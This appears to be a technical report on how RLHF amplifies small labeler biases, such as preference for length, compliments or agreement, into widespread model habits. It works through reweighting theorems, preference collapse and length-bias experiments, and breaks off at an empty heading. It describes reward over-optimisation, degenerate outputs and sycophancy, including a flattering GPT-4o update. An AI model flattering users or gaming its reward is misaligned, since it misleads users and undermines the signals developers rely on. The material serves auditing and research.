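# How reinforcement learning turns mild preference biases into dominant model behaviour, and whether output statistics can reveal it

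## How preference training works and what counts as amplification

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It is one of the standard steps in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. The people who make these judgements may slightly prefer answers that are longer, flatter the person asking or sound confident. Training can turn such a slight preference into a habit that appears in most of a model's output, a process known as amplification. Amplification is hard to notice because each long or flattering answer may look ordinary when read alone.

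### The training pipeline

Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. This produces the pretrained base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

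Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to answer prompts. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for this pipeline. Reinforcement learning then starts from the fine-tuned model. Because this model can give many different answers to the same prompt, researchers treat it as a probability distribution over answers, called a policy.

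Next, the model writes several answers to a prompt and labelers compare them. The records of which answer they preferred are the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Any two of these labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so many of the choices were close. When two answers are about equally good, length or tone can easily determine which one a labeler prefers.

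Labelers cannot score the millions of answers that reinforcement learning goes through, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a copy of the starting model with a new output layer that gives each answer a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

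Only the difference between the two scores matters. A difference of 0 means that labelers choose A 50% of the time, 0.2 means about 55%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log P(preferred answer wins), which is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

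The formula does not account for why a labeler chose an answer. Suppose that labelers pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A well-fitted reward model then scores the longer answer 0.2 higher, whether or not the extra words are useful. A reward model can also reward length more than people do. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, tested reward models on summaries that labelers had improved with small edits. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

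Reinforcement learning then changes the policy itself. The model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one samples answers from the new policy, takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages the results. The unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. The parameter β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training can move the model further to increase reward. *How RLHF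 Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β this way, but Lambert and most older papers use it for the weight on the penalty, so a larger β there means less pressure.

Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

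Two common methods use the same preference data differently. In best-of-N, the developer leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model favours, so N plays the role of β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. For the policy that best satisfies the objective above, the reward of an answer equals (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting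 model as the reference for both. A bias in the preference pairs still reaches the policy, but an auditor has no separate reward model to examine for it.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely run this sequence just once in production systems; they keep updating the preference data and reward models, and some of the preferences come from AI judges with their own biases. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. Changing the weights in such a mix can strengthen a bias that another signal had been limiting.

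### Amplification relative to what?

Amplification is a rise in the rate or intensity of some feature during preference training, relative to a stated baseline. The feature rate is the share of a model's answers, over a fixed set of prompts, that show the feature. Three baselines are in use, and the same model can show amplification against one but not another.

In an invented example, the feature is opening an answer with praise for the question. The pretrained base model does this in 10% of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning raises the rate to 40% because the people who wrote the example answers were polite. Labelers then compare pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers. When only one answer in a pair opens with praise, they choose it 62.5% of the time, so 46% of the preferred answers open with praise. After reinforcement learning, the model opens 44% of its answers with praise.

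| Baseline | Rate in the baseline | Rate after training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | 10% | 44% | More than a fourfold rise |
| Starting model | 40% | 44% | A rise of four points |
| Preferred answers in the data | 46% | 44% | No amplification |

Each of these verdicts is correct for its baseline. The pretrained base model is the right baseline for judging everything that happened after pretraining, but using it here to judge reinforcement learning attributes to that stage a rise that fine-tuning caused. The preferred answers are the most demanding baseline. A policy that imitated them would reach 46%, so only a higher figure would show that training had gone beyond the labelers' choices. The starting model is the sensible default because comparing against it isolates the effect of preference training.

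Even the default baseline needs care when training runs in rounds, because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. A rise of four points per round looks minor when each round is compared with its own starting model, but over five rounds it adds up to twenty points. The terms used in the literature can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues measure amplification against what they call the base policy, but in their best-of-N experiments this is an instruction-tuned model, which this report would call a starting model.

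A feature can also grow by becoming more frequent or more intense. Suppose that 20 answers in 100 contain ten words of praise each and the rest contain none. Training could raise the number of answers with praise to 40, or it could keep the number at 20 and raise the praise in each to twenty words. Average praise per answer doubles from two words to four in both cases, so the average alone doesn't show which change occurred. Shapira and colleagues allow for both by scoring agreement with the user on a scale from 0 to 1, but they use only yes or no when they trace the effect back to labelers.

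What to measure depends on whether a behaviour can change in frequency, intensity or both. Every answer has a length, so length can change only in degree. Agreement with a false claim is closer to yes-or-no. Expressions of doubt can change in both ways, since a model may hedge more often or more heavily. A yes-or-no count also depends on the analyst's threshold. If an answer counts as flattering only when it contains more than ten words of praise, a model that starts praising at greater length will be counted as flattering more often, even if it praises no more often than before.

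### Strange outputs and shifted mixtures

Heavy optimisation against a reward model can produce text with flaws that any reviewer would notice. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised one summarisation policy, to a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting model. Its summaries of two very different posts, one about questions over old scars and one about a girlfriend who kept talking to her ex, shared the same misspelling ("thoghtwise"), the same run of question marks and the same closing plea, "pls halp". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts another OpenAI case, in which Paul Christiano's team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties earned very high scores, and the model came to steer its text towards one whatever the prompt. The prose may have been fluent, but a reader could spot the problem from one story on another subject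 that ended at a wedding, and confirm it with a second.

Mild amplification, by contrast, changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. In the idealised account of Shapira and colleagues, reinforcement learning raises the probability of the starting model's high-reward answers and lowers that of the rest. Suppose that the share of answers agreeing with a user's mistake rises from 20% to 40%. The old model could have produced any of these answers, and an agreeing answer is only twice as likely to come from the new model as from the old. A reviewer who reads just one therefore learns very little about whether the model has changed, and needs many answers to estimate how the share has shifted.

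A KL penalty strong enough to keep the text coherent can still allow a large change in the model's habits. Doubling a feature's rate from 20% to 40% can raise the KL divergence by only about 0.1 nats, if the relative probabilities stay the same among answers with the feature and among those without it. The garbled summaries had a divergence of 250 nats. The change is easiest on prompts where the starting model was undecided. Shapira and colleagues show that reweighting can change little where that model gave nearly the same kind of answer every time.

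Lambert makes a related distinction between reward over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, and a qualitative decline in which models become verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking. The two distinctions only partly overlap, because a policy can over-optimise its reward and still write normal-looking sentences.

Answer length shows how far a model's output can drift while still looking normal. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of preference data. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical ones and from 59 to 94 in conversation, although the preferences only slightly favoured longer answers. An answer of 230 tokens is unremarkable to a reader, but it was no longer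 typical of the starting model, as the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped on either question-answering set. After a large shift, text can therefore look normal but be unlikely under the starting model, whereas after a small shift it is still likely.

Checking many answers can still miss a bias if no evaluation measures it. Before OpenAI released a noticeably sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the company's behavioural evaluations generally looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

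Anyone who trains or audits such a model needs to know how far a bias of a given size will grow under a given amount of training pressure. They also need to trace a habit from the outputs back through the reward model to the preference data, which is easiest for length and formatting. Measurements before and after training can show whether sycophancy and hedging follow the same course or whether some features move the other way. If training changes the mixture of answers, auditors need to know which output statistics would reveal the change, how many answers they would have to sample, and whether those statistics would have caught the failures that reached the public. When a statistic detects a shift, someone has to decide whether it is a fault and, if so, what to change.

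## Predicting how far a small bias will grow

How far a feature spreads during preference training depends on how often the starting model already shows it, how much extra reward it earns and how strongly training favours reward. A short formula connects these quantities for an idealised form of RLHF. Shapira and colleagues used the formula to prove five theorems that link labelers' choices to the trained model's behaviour.

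### Reweighting the starting model's answers

Take a single prompt. If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the policy that best satisfied the RLHF objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) would be

new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

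The proof is short. Rearranged, the formula is the expression for the reward that DPO uses, with (1/β) × log Z as the constant. Putting that expression into the objective turns the score of any candidate policy into

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(candidate ‖ reweighted policy)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence is zero only when the candidate is the reweighted policy itself, so every other policy scores lower.

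Under this formula, if one answer scores d points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e^(βd). Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a prompt compliment the user. When only one of two answers has a compliment, labelers choose it 55% of the time, a labeler margin of 5 points above an even split. Suppose also that the reward depends only on whether an answer has a compliment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between answers with and without a compliment is log(55/45), or about 0.2. Reweighting then multiplies the odds of a compliment, which start at 1 to 9, by (55/45)^β.

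| Pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with a compliment | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 20 | 55 | 86% | 1.59 |

A model that only imitated the preferred answers would stay close to where it began. Both answers contain a compliment in 1% of random pairs, and only one does in 18%. The answer with the compliment is preferred in 55% of those mixed pairs, so compliments appear in 1% + 0.55 × 18% = 10.9% of preferred answers, compared with 10% of all answers. Reinforcement learning goes further because it keeps raising the probability of higher-scoring answers until the KL penalty stops it.

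The compliment's share of answers follows an S-shaped curve as β rises. Each unit of β adds 0.2 to its log-odds, so the compliment appears in 50% of answers at a β of about 11 and in 90% at about 22. By comparison, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained models at settings equivalent to β = 1, 2 and 10.

### The size and direction of the shift

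Theorem 1 covers any bounded numerical feature g of an answer. For one prompt,

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, and it is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have a higher e^(βr). The equation is exact at any pressure. Its right-hand side depends only on the starting model and the reward model, so a developer could in principle compute the shift before training the policy.

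For a yes-or-no feature with a starting rate p, the equation becomes

change in rate = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the feature and M₀ is the average among those without it. In the compliment example at β = 10, one can set the lower reward to 0, which gives M₁ = 7.44, M₀ = 1 and Z = 1.64. The change is 0.09 × 6.44 / 1.64, or 35 points, which takes the rate from 10% to 45% as in the table.

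Theorem 2 covers weak pressure. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the feature's rate changes by roughly β × p × (1 − p) × reward tilt. The reward tilt is the average reward of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it, here 0.2. The approximation predicts a rate of 11.8% at β = 1, close to the exact 12.0%, but only 28% at β = 10, where the exact rate is 45%. The theorem guarantees that a positive covariance raises the rate over some range of small β, but it does not give the width of that range.

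The factor p × (1 − p) weights each prompt's tilt, so prompts on which the model was undecided count most. Suppose the model shows a feature half the time on one prompt, with a tilt of −0.1, and 2% of the time on another, with a tilt of +0.3. The average tilt is positive, but weak training lowers the overall rate because the fall on the first prompt is about four times the rise on the second. An auditor who averages tilts without these weights can get the direction wrong.

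### From labelers' choices to the reward tilt

Theorem 4 shows that the tilt can come only from mixed pairs in the preference data, where exactly one answer has the feature. If both answers contain compliments, or neither does, comparing them does not directly show whether labelers favour compliments.

With unlimited data, the reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted win rates equal the labelers' actual ones. The difference in reward between two answers then equals the log-odds that labelers prefer the first, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of winning to its probability of losing. Averaging these log-odds over mixed pairs gives the tilt exactly. This result requires that a single scale of scores can reproduce all the labelers' choices for the prompt.

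The tilt is specific to each prompt, which matters for sycophancy. Labelers may favour answers that agree with the user both when the user supports gun control and when the user opposes it. Balancing the two sides of the debate in the data would then leave the preference for agreement in place. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this preference is stronger when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, because an answer that agrees with the prompt then also agrees with the person judging it.

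Theorem 5 relaxes the requirement of a single scale. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting win rates on mixed pairs, and suppose that all actual and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. The tilt is then at least the labelers' average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). This bound is weak for a mild bias. If win rates range from 10% to 90% and the average log-odds is 0.2, the bound guarantees a positive tilt only when the average error is below about 1.8 percentage points.

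Labelers' preferences can also be circular, in which case no single scale fits them. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers, two of which agree with the user. Labelers prefer the second answer to the fourth 98% of the time, the fourth to the third 94% of the time, and the third to the second 64% of the time. On mixed pairs, their average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07.

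### Best-of-N and the effect of noise

Theorem 3 gives a similar result for best-of-N. The shift equals N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for answers near the top of the ranking.

In the compliment example, the rate can be calculated without covariance. If every answer with a compliment outscores every answer without one, the selected answer lacks a compliment only when all N draws lack it. The share of selected answers with a compliment is therefore 1 − 0.9^N, or 34% at N = 4 and 81% at N = 16. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A labeler margin of a tenth of a point would produce the same 81% if the reward model learned it perfectly and nothing else affected the score.

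In practice, accuracy, clarity and many other qualities also affect the score. Suppose that rewards for answers with compliments and for answers without them each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average gap between the two groups is still 0.2. Best-of-16 then selects an answer with a compliment only about 13.5% of the time, because other qualities usually determine which answer scores highest. This variation also makes the gap look smaller in the overall win rate. With a gap of 0.2, answers with compliments now win about 54% of mixed pairs, so an observed 55% would imply a larger gap.

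For the reweighted policy, noise that is the same in both groups multiplies M₁ and M₀ by the same factor and cancels, so the rate at β = 10 is still 45%. But the KL divergence is now about 50 nats instead of 0.4, because training also shifts the policy towards answers that score well for other reasons. A developer who stopped at 10 nats would reach a β of only about 4.5 and a compliment rate of 21%. Forecasts for a given β can therefore differ widely from forecasts for a given KL divergence.

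The cancellation also depends on the scores having equal spread in both groups. If the standard deviation is 0.2 among answers with compliments and 0.3 among the rest, the rate at β = 10 falls to 6%, even though answers with compliments still score higher on average.

### When the average tilt misleads

A feature that is very rare or nearly universal changes little in percentage points. With the same reward gap and no noise, a β of 10 takes a feature from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 99% to 99.9%. A confident starting model is therefore hard to shift at moderate pressure. Rarity only delays growth, however, and the feature that starts at 0.1% would reach 50% at a β of about 34.

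Rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction in which training shifts a bias. Following a construction in the appendix of Shapira and colleagues, suppose that every answer with a compliment has a reward of 1. Among the answers without one, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% are outstanding, with a reward of 5. Answers with a compliment score 0.95 higher on average, so weak training favours them. Their rate rises from 10% to 14% at β = 0.5, then falls to 11% at β = 1 and 0.4% at β = 2, where the outstanding answers dominate. Conversely, if a few flattering answers earn exceptional rewards, strong training can amplify flattery even though the average flattering answer scores badly.

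A majority of wins does not guarantee a positive tilt either. Suppose that nine in ten compliments are pleasant, and labelers choose an answer with one of these over an answer without a compliment 60% of the time. The tenth is cloying, and labelers choose an answer with it only 1% of the time. Answers with compliments still win 54% of mixed pairs. However, a 60% win rate has a log-odds of +0.4 and a 1% win rate has a log-odds of −4.6, so the average across all compliments is −0.09.

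The negative tilt in this example would wrongly reassure an auditor. The compliment rate falls only while β is below about 0.1. Stronger training nearly eliminates the cloying answers and then favours the pleasant ones, so the rate is 13% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 10. The sign of the average tilt is a test suited to weak pressure, although it did predict the direction of change in Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N experiments.

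Comparing M₁ with M₀ at the intended β avoids this error, and Shapira and colleagues use the ratio of the two to set a reward penalty that would cancel the growth. However, both averages can depend heavily on answers that are rare in the starting model, and a small sample may miss them. In the earlier example, a sample of 50 answers without compliments would include none of the outstanding ones about 60% of the time, and the forecast would then get the direction of change wrong.

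### Preference collapse

The formula multiplies the starting probability by a reward term, and the starting probability can matter more. Xiao and colleagues examined this using a different standard of success, in which a well-aligned model should give competing answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should choose apples 70% of the time.

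RLHF does not train a model to match labelers' preference rates, even with a perfect reward model. At β = 1, the trained model's odds between two answers equal the starting model's odds times the labelers' odds. The compliment example therefore ends at 12%, although labelers prefer compliments 55% of the time. It would end at 55% only if the starting model were evenly split. If the starting model chose an answer over its rival 0.1% of the time and 90% of labelers preferred that answer, the trained model would still choose it less than 1% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this failure preference collapse. They show that a broad family of alternatives to the KL divergence has the same flaw, because each still compares the trained model with the starting model.

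As evidence, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' relative probabilities for the two answers were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is the cause. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length. This makes the test a poor measure of lost opinions. A model may give a tiny probability to one particular 200-token defence of a view and still often defend that view in other words. The combined rate of all answers that express the view is a better measure.

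They also replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce meaningless text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. A second version applied the term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This version cut the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B.

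Preference collapse depends partly on the starting model's probabilities and partly on the reward, which are separate terms of the same formula. If two answers earn equal rewards, reweighting leaves their ratio unchanged, so an answer that was rare in the starting model stays rare. The reward term makes a bias grow. Xiao and colleagues note that with no KL penalty, a preference of 51% to 49% would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and says the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that under common settings, including weak penalties and equal rewards for all correct answers, the ideal policy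 itself tends to concentrate on few answers.

This is consistent with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse at any finite β. The proof guarantees only that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is weak protection, because an answer that appears once in a billion samples meets the condition, and users will almost never see it.

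### A taste for typical text

A labeler bias need not favour any particular feature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers prefer typical text, meaning text that is familiar and predictable, and that this preference narrows the whole range of a model's answers. They use the probability that a pretrained base model gives to an answer as the measure of typicality, and write the reward as

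r = true usefulness + α × log(base probability)

leaving out a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. If the base model is also the starting model, the reweighting formula gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true usefulness)

When α is positive, the exponent is above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones when the answers are equally useful. If the only choices are two short answers with starting probabilities of 90% and 10%, an exponent of 1.57 cuts the second to 3%. Typicality bias can therefore work against a direct preference for a rare feature.

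To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation higher on this log-probability measure than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

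These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity or completeness, and typical text may simply be easier to read. The units also don't match, because the estimates use log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. At β = 10, putting α = 0.57 into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. For answers of 100 tokens, the per-token estimate implies an α of only 0.0057 for the whole answer and an exponent of about 1.06. The first exponent would turn a 2-to-1 ratio between equally useful answers into 104 to 1, and the second would turn it into about 2.1 to 1.

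Lost variety is nonetheless easy to recover with a different prompt. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same pun about getting mugged every time, but when asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different ones. Across creative writing tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that such prompts raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the trained models could still produce answers they rarely gave by default.

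Names in fiction show the same narrowing in more recent models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring in stories from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if there were only 14 equally common names.

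Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite typicality bias, labelers' preference for typical text, as a root cause, but did not test this. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Repetition in the training examples can therefore produce the same symptom without typicality bias.

### Limited data, real optimisers and real reward models

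The theorems that start from labelers' choices assume unlimited preference data. In practice, developers have to estimate the labeler margin from a limited sample, and the exponential magnifies any error. Suppose that compliments appear in 10% of answers before training, and that labelers choose the answer with the compliment in 550 of 1,000 mixed pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 52% to 58%. At β = 10, the forecast for the compliment rate after training runs from 19% to 74%. A developer would need about 5,600 random pairs to get 1,000 mixed ones.

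More data would make the forecast more precise but would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) draws this distinction for the loss of variety. The researchers fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers to the same question from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as in the human data. With enough examples, all four models came close to the human level. Their analysis shows that limited data can leave a model trained by imitation either too uniform or too varied. They note that preference training differs because its objective itself reduces variety, and this effect persists however many comparisons developers collect.

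The theorems about the reweighted policy also assume that training finds the best policy. Shapira and colleagues expect standard algorithms to come close to it only when developers run them nearly to convergence on a model that is flexible enough. A run that stops early will usually end closer to the starting model than its nominal β implies, so the measured KL divergence is a useful check on any forecast.

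Optimisation can also produce behaviour that the formula would not predict. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of answers about driving. On 600 unseen lists, the model picked the best answer 99.5% of the time. But when it generated its own answers, almost all of them turned into repetitions of "textt", a token that had an extremely low probability under the base model. Ideal reweighting would do this only if such text earned an enormous reward.

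Li and colleagues traced the failure to a shift in the model's internal representations that lowered the scores of good and bad answers together. The loss depends on differences between scores, so the shift barely changed it. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed in this way. Their main loss compares average log-probabilities per token and has no KL penalty, so it is not the objective in the theorems. Standard DPO, which has the reweighted policy as its target, did not collapse even with three times the basic training budget. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a risk in variants of preference training than evidence against the formula.

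The assumption about the reward model is probably the least realistic. In the theorems, the reward model can assign any score to any answer on each prompt separately, as if labelers had compared every possible pair. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts and must generalise from a small sample of comparisons. It may miss a bias that labelers show only on certain prompts. It may also learn a general rule, such as that longer answers are better, and apply it to prompts for which labelers compared no answers.

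## Tracing length and formatting from preference data to outputs

Length is the easiest feature to trace through preference training because every answer has a length and a program can count it. An auditor needs a measurement at each stage: the share of preference pairs in which the longer answer won, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length among several answers to the same prompt, and the policy's mean answer length before and after training. Singhal and colleagues took all three measurements in 2023, though on models that are now old.

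### Length at every stage

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy for each of three datasets, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The datasets' preference labels come from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared about 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair under different instructions, such as an added request for unhelpful output, and those instructions, not a judge, determine which reply counts as preferred.

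| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Growth in length | 130% | 27% | 59% |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 0.72 means that length alone accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

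The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers from before and after training into length bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average rewards within each bin. A rise within a bin cannot come from longer answers. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins. Few bins on WebGPT and Stack contained answers from both models, so the researchers repeated the calculation on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, and the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. The calculation counts every effect of the extra words as an effect of length, including the effect of useful detail, so it does not show that the added text was padding.

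### Why the mildest bias went with the largest growth

Labelers' preference for longer answers was weakest in the WebGPT data, yet the WebGPT policy's answers grew the most. A forecast based only on the strength of that preference would have ranked the datasets wrongly.

Part of the discrepancy arises because the researchers cut off test answers at 256 tokens. The Stack answers already averaged 203 tokens before training, so they had little room to grow, and they averaged about 256 afterwards. Singhal and colleagues note that the trained policy tended to write without stopping, so the measured 27% increase understates the growth in length.

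WebGPT answers grew more than RLCD answers even though both started well below the limit, so the limit does not explain the difference. What the reward models learned is a better explanation. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded how far the preferred answer outscored the rejected one in each pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, which means the reward model had barely learned to distinguish the two answers. Where the gap was large, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. When the reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored a longer answer above a shorter one that was labelled as preferred. The reward model seems to have learned a rule about length from a small set of easy pairs and then applied it to the rest.

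This pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where the reward model learned little besides length. It picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of test pairs, only about 6 percentage points better than always choosing the longer one. The reward models for Stack and RLCD beat that rule by about 10 and 17 points. When a reward model detects few differences in quality besides length, writing longer answers becomes the most reliable way for the policy to raise its score.

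These three datasets show that a small margin in the preference data does not guarantee a small effect in the outputs. They are too few to establish a general rule, especially since they also differ in topic and starting length.

The direction of the effect also depends on what the labels measure. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and reinforcement learning against it did not lengthen the policy's answers.

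### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. The reward was highest at a target length and fell on either side of it. They used 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models to compare the resulting policy with the starting model.

The policy trained only on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. A developer could not have told from the win rates alone which policies had learned from preference data.

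A control experiment suggests that AI judges' preference for long answers does not fully explain these results. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, length-only training produced answers of 167 tokens that won 53%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to add description instead. On Stack, however, all of these methods won between 57% and 59%.

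### Changing the algorithm or the data

The researchers then tried to stop answers from growing longer by making four changes to the reinforcement learning step: a stronger KL penalty, a penalty on length, rescaled rewards and the removal of very long answers from training. On WebGPT, the length penalty stopped the reward from rising. The other changes cut the mean length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, but also lowered the reward. Across all three datasets, every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the starting model.

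Changing the preference data had more varied effects. To balance a dataset, the researchers grouped answer pairs by their difference in length, then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often in each group. On Stack, this lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained with the balanced data gave answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 after standard training. The simulated judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time.

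The same treatment failed on the other datasets. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right on only 52.6% of test pairs, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the preferred answer in the balanced pairs. The treatment may have worked on Stack because that dataset contained other features that were easy to learn.

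Another method added preference pairs in which a relevant answer was preferred to an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this roughly halved the correlation between length and reward, to 0.35, without any loss of accuracy, and the policy's answers fell to 139 tokens. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation to 0.43, but the answers grew to 112 tokens, versus 94 after standard training. A lower correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter outputs, so an auditor has to measure the policy's outputs as well.

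### Isolating a feature with rewritten answers

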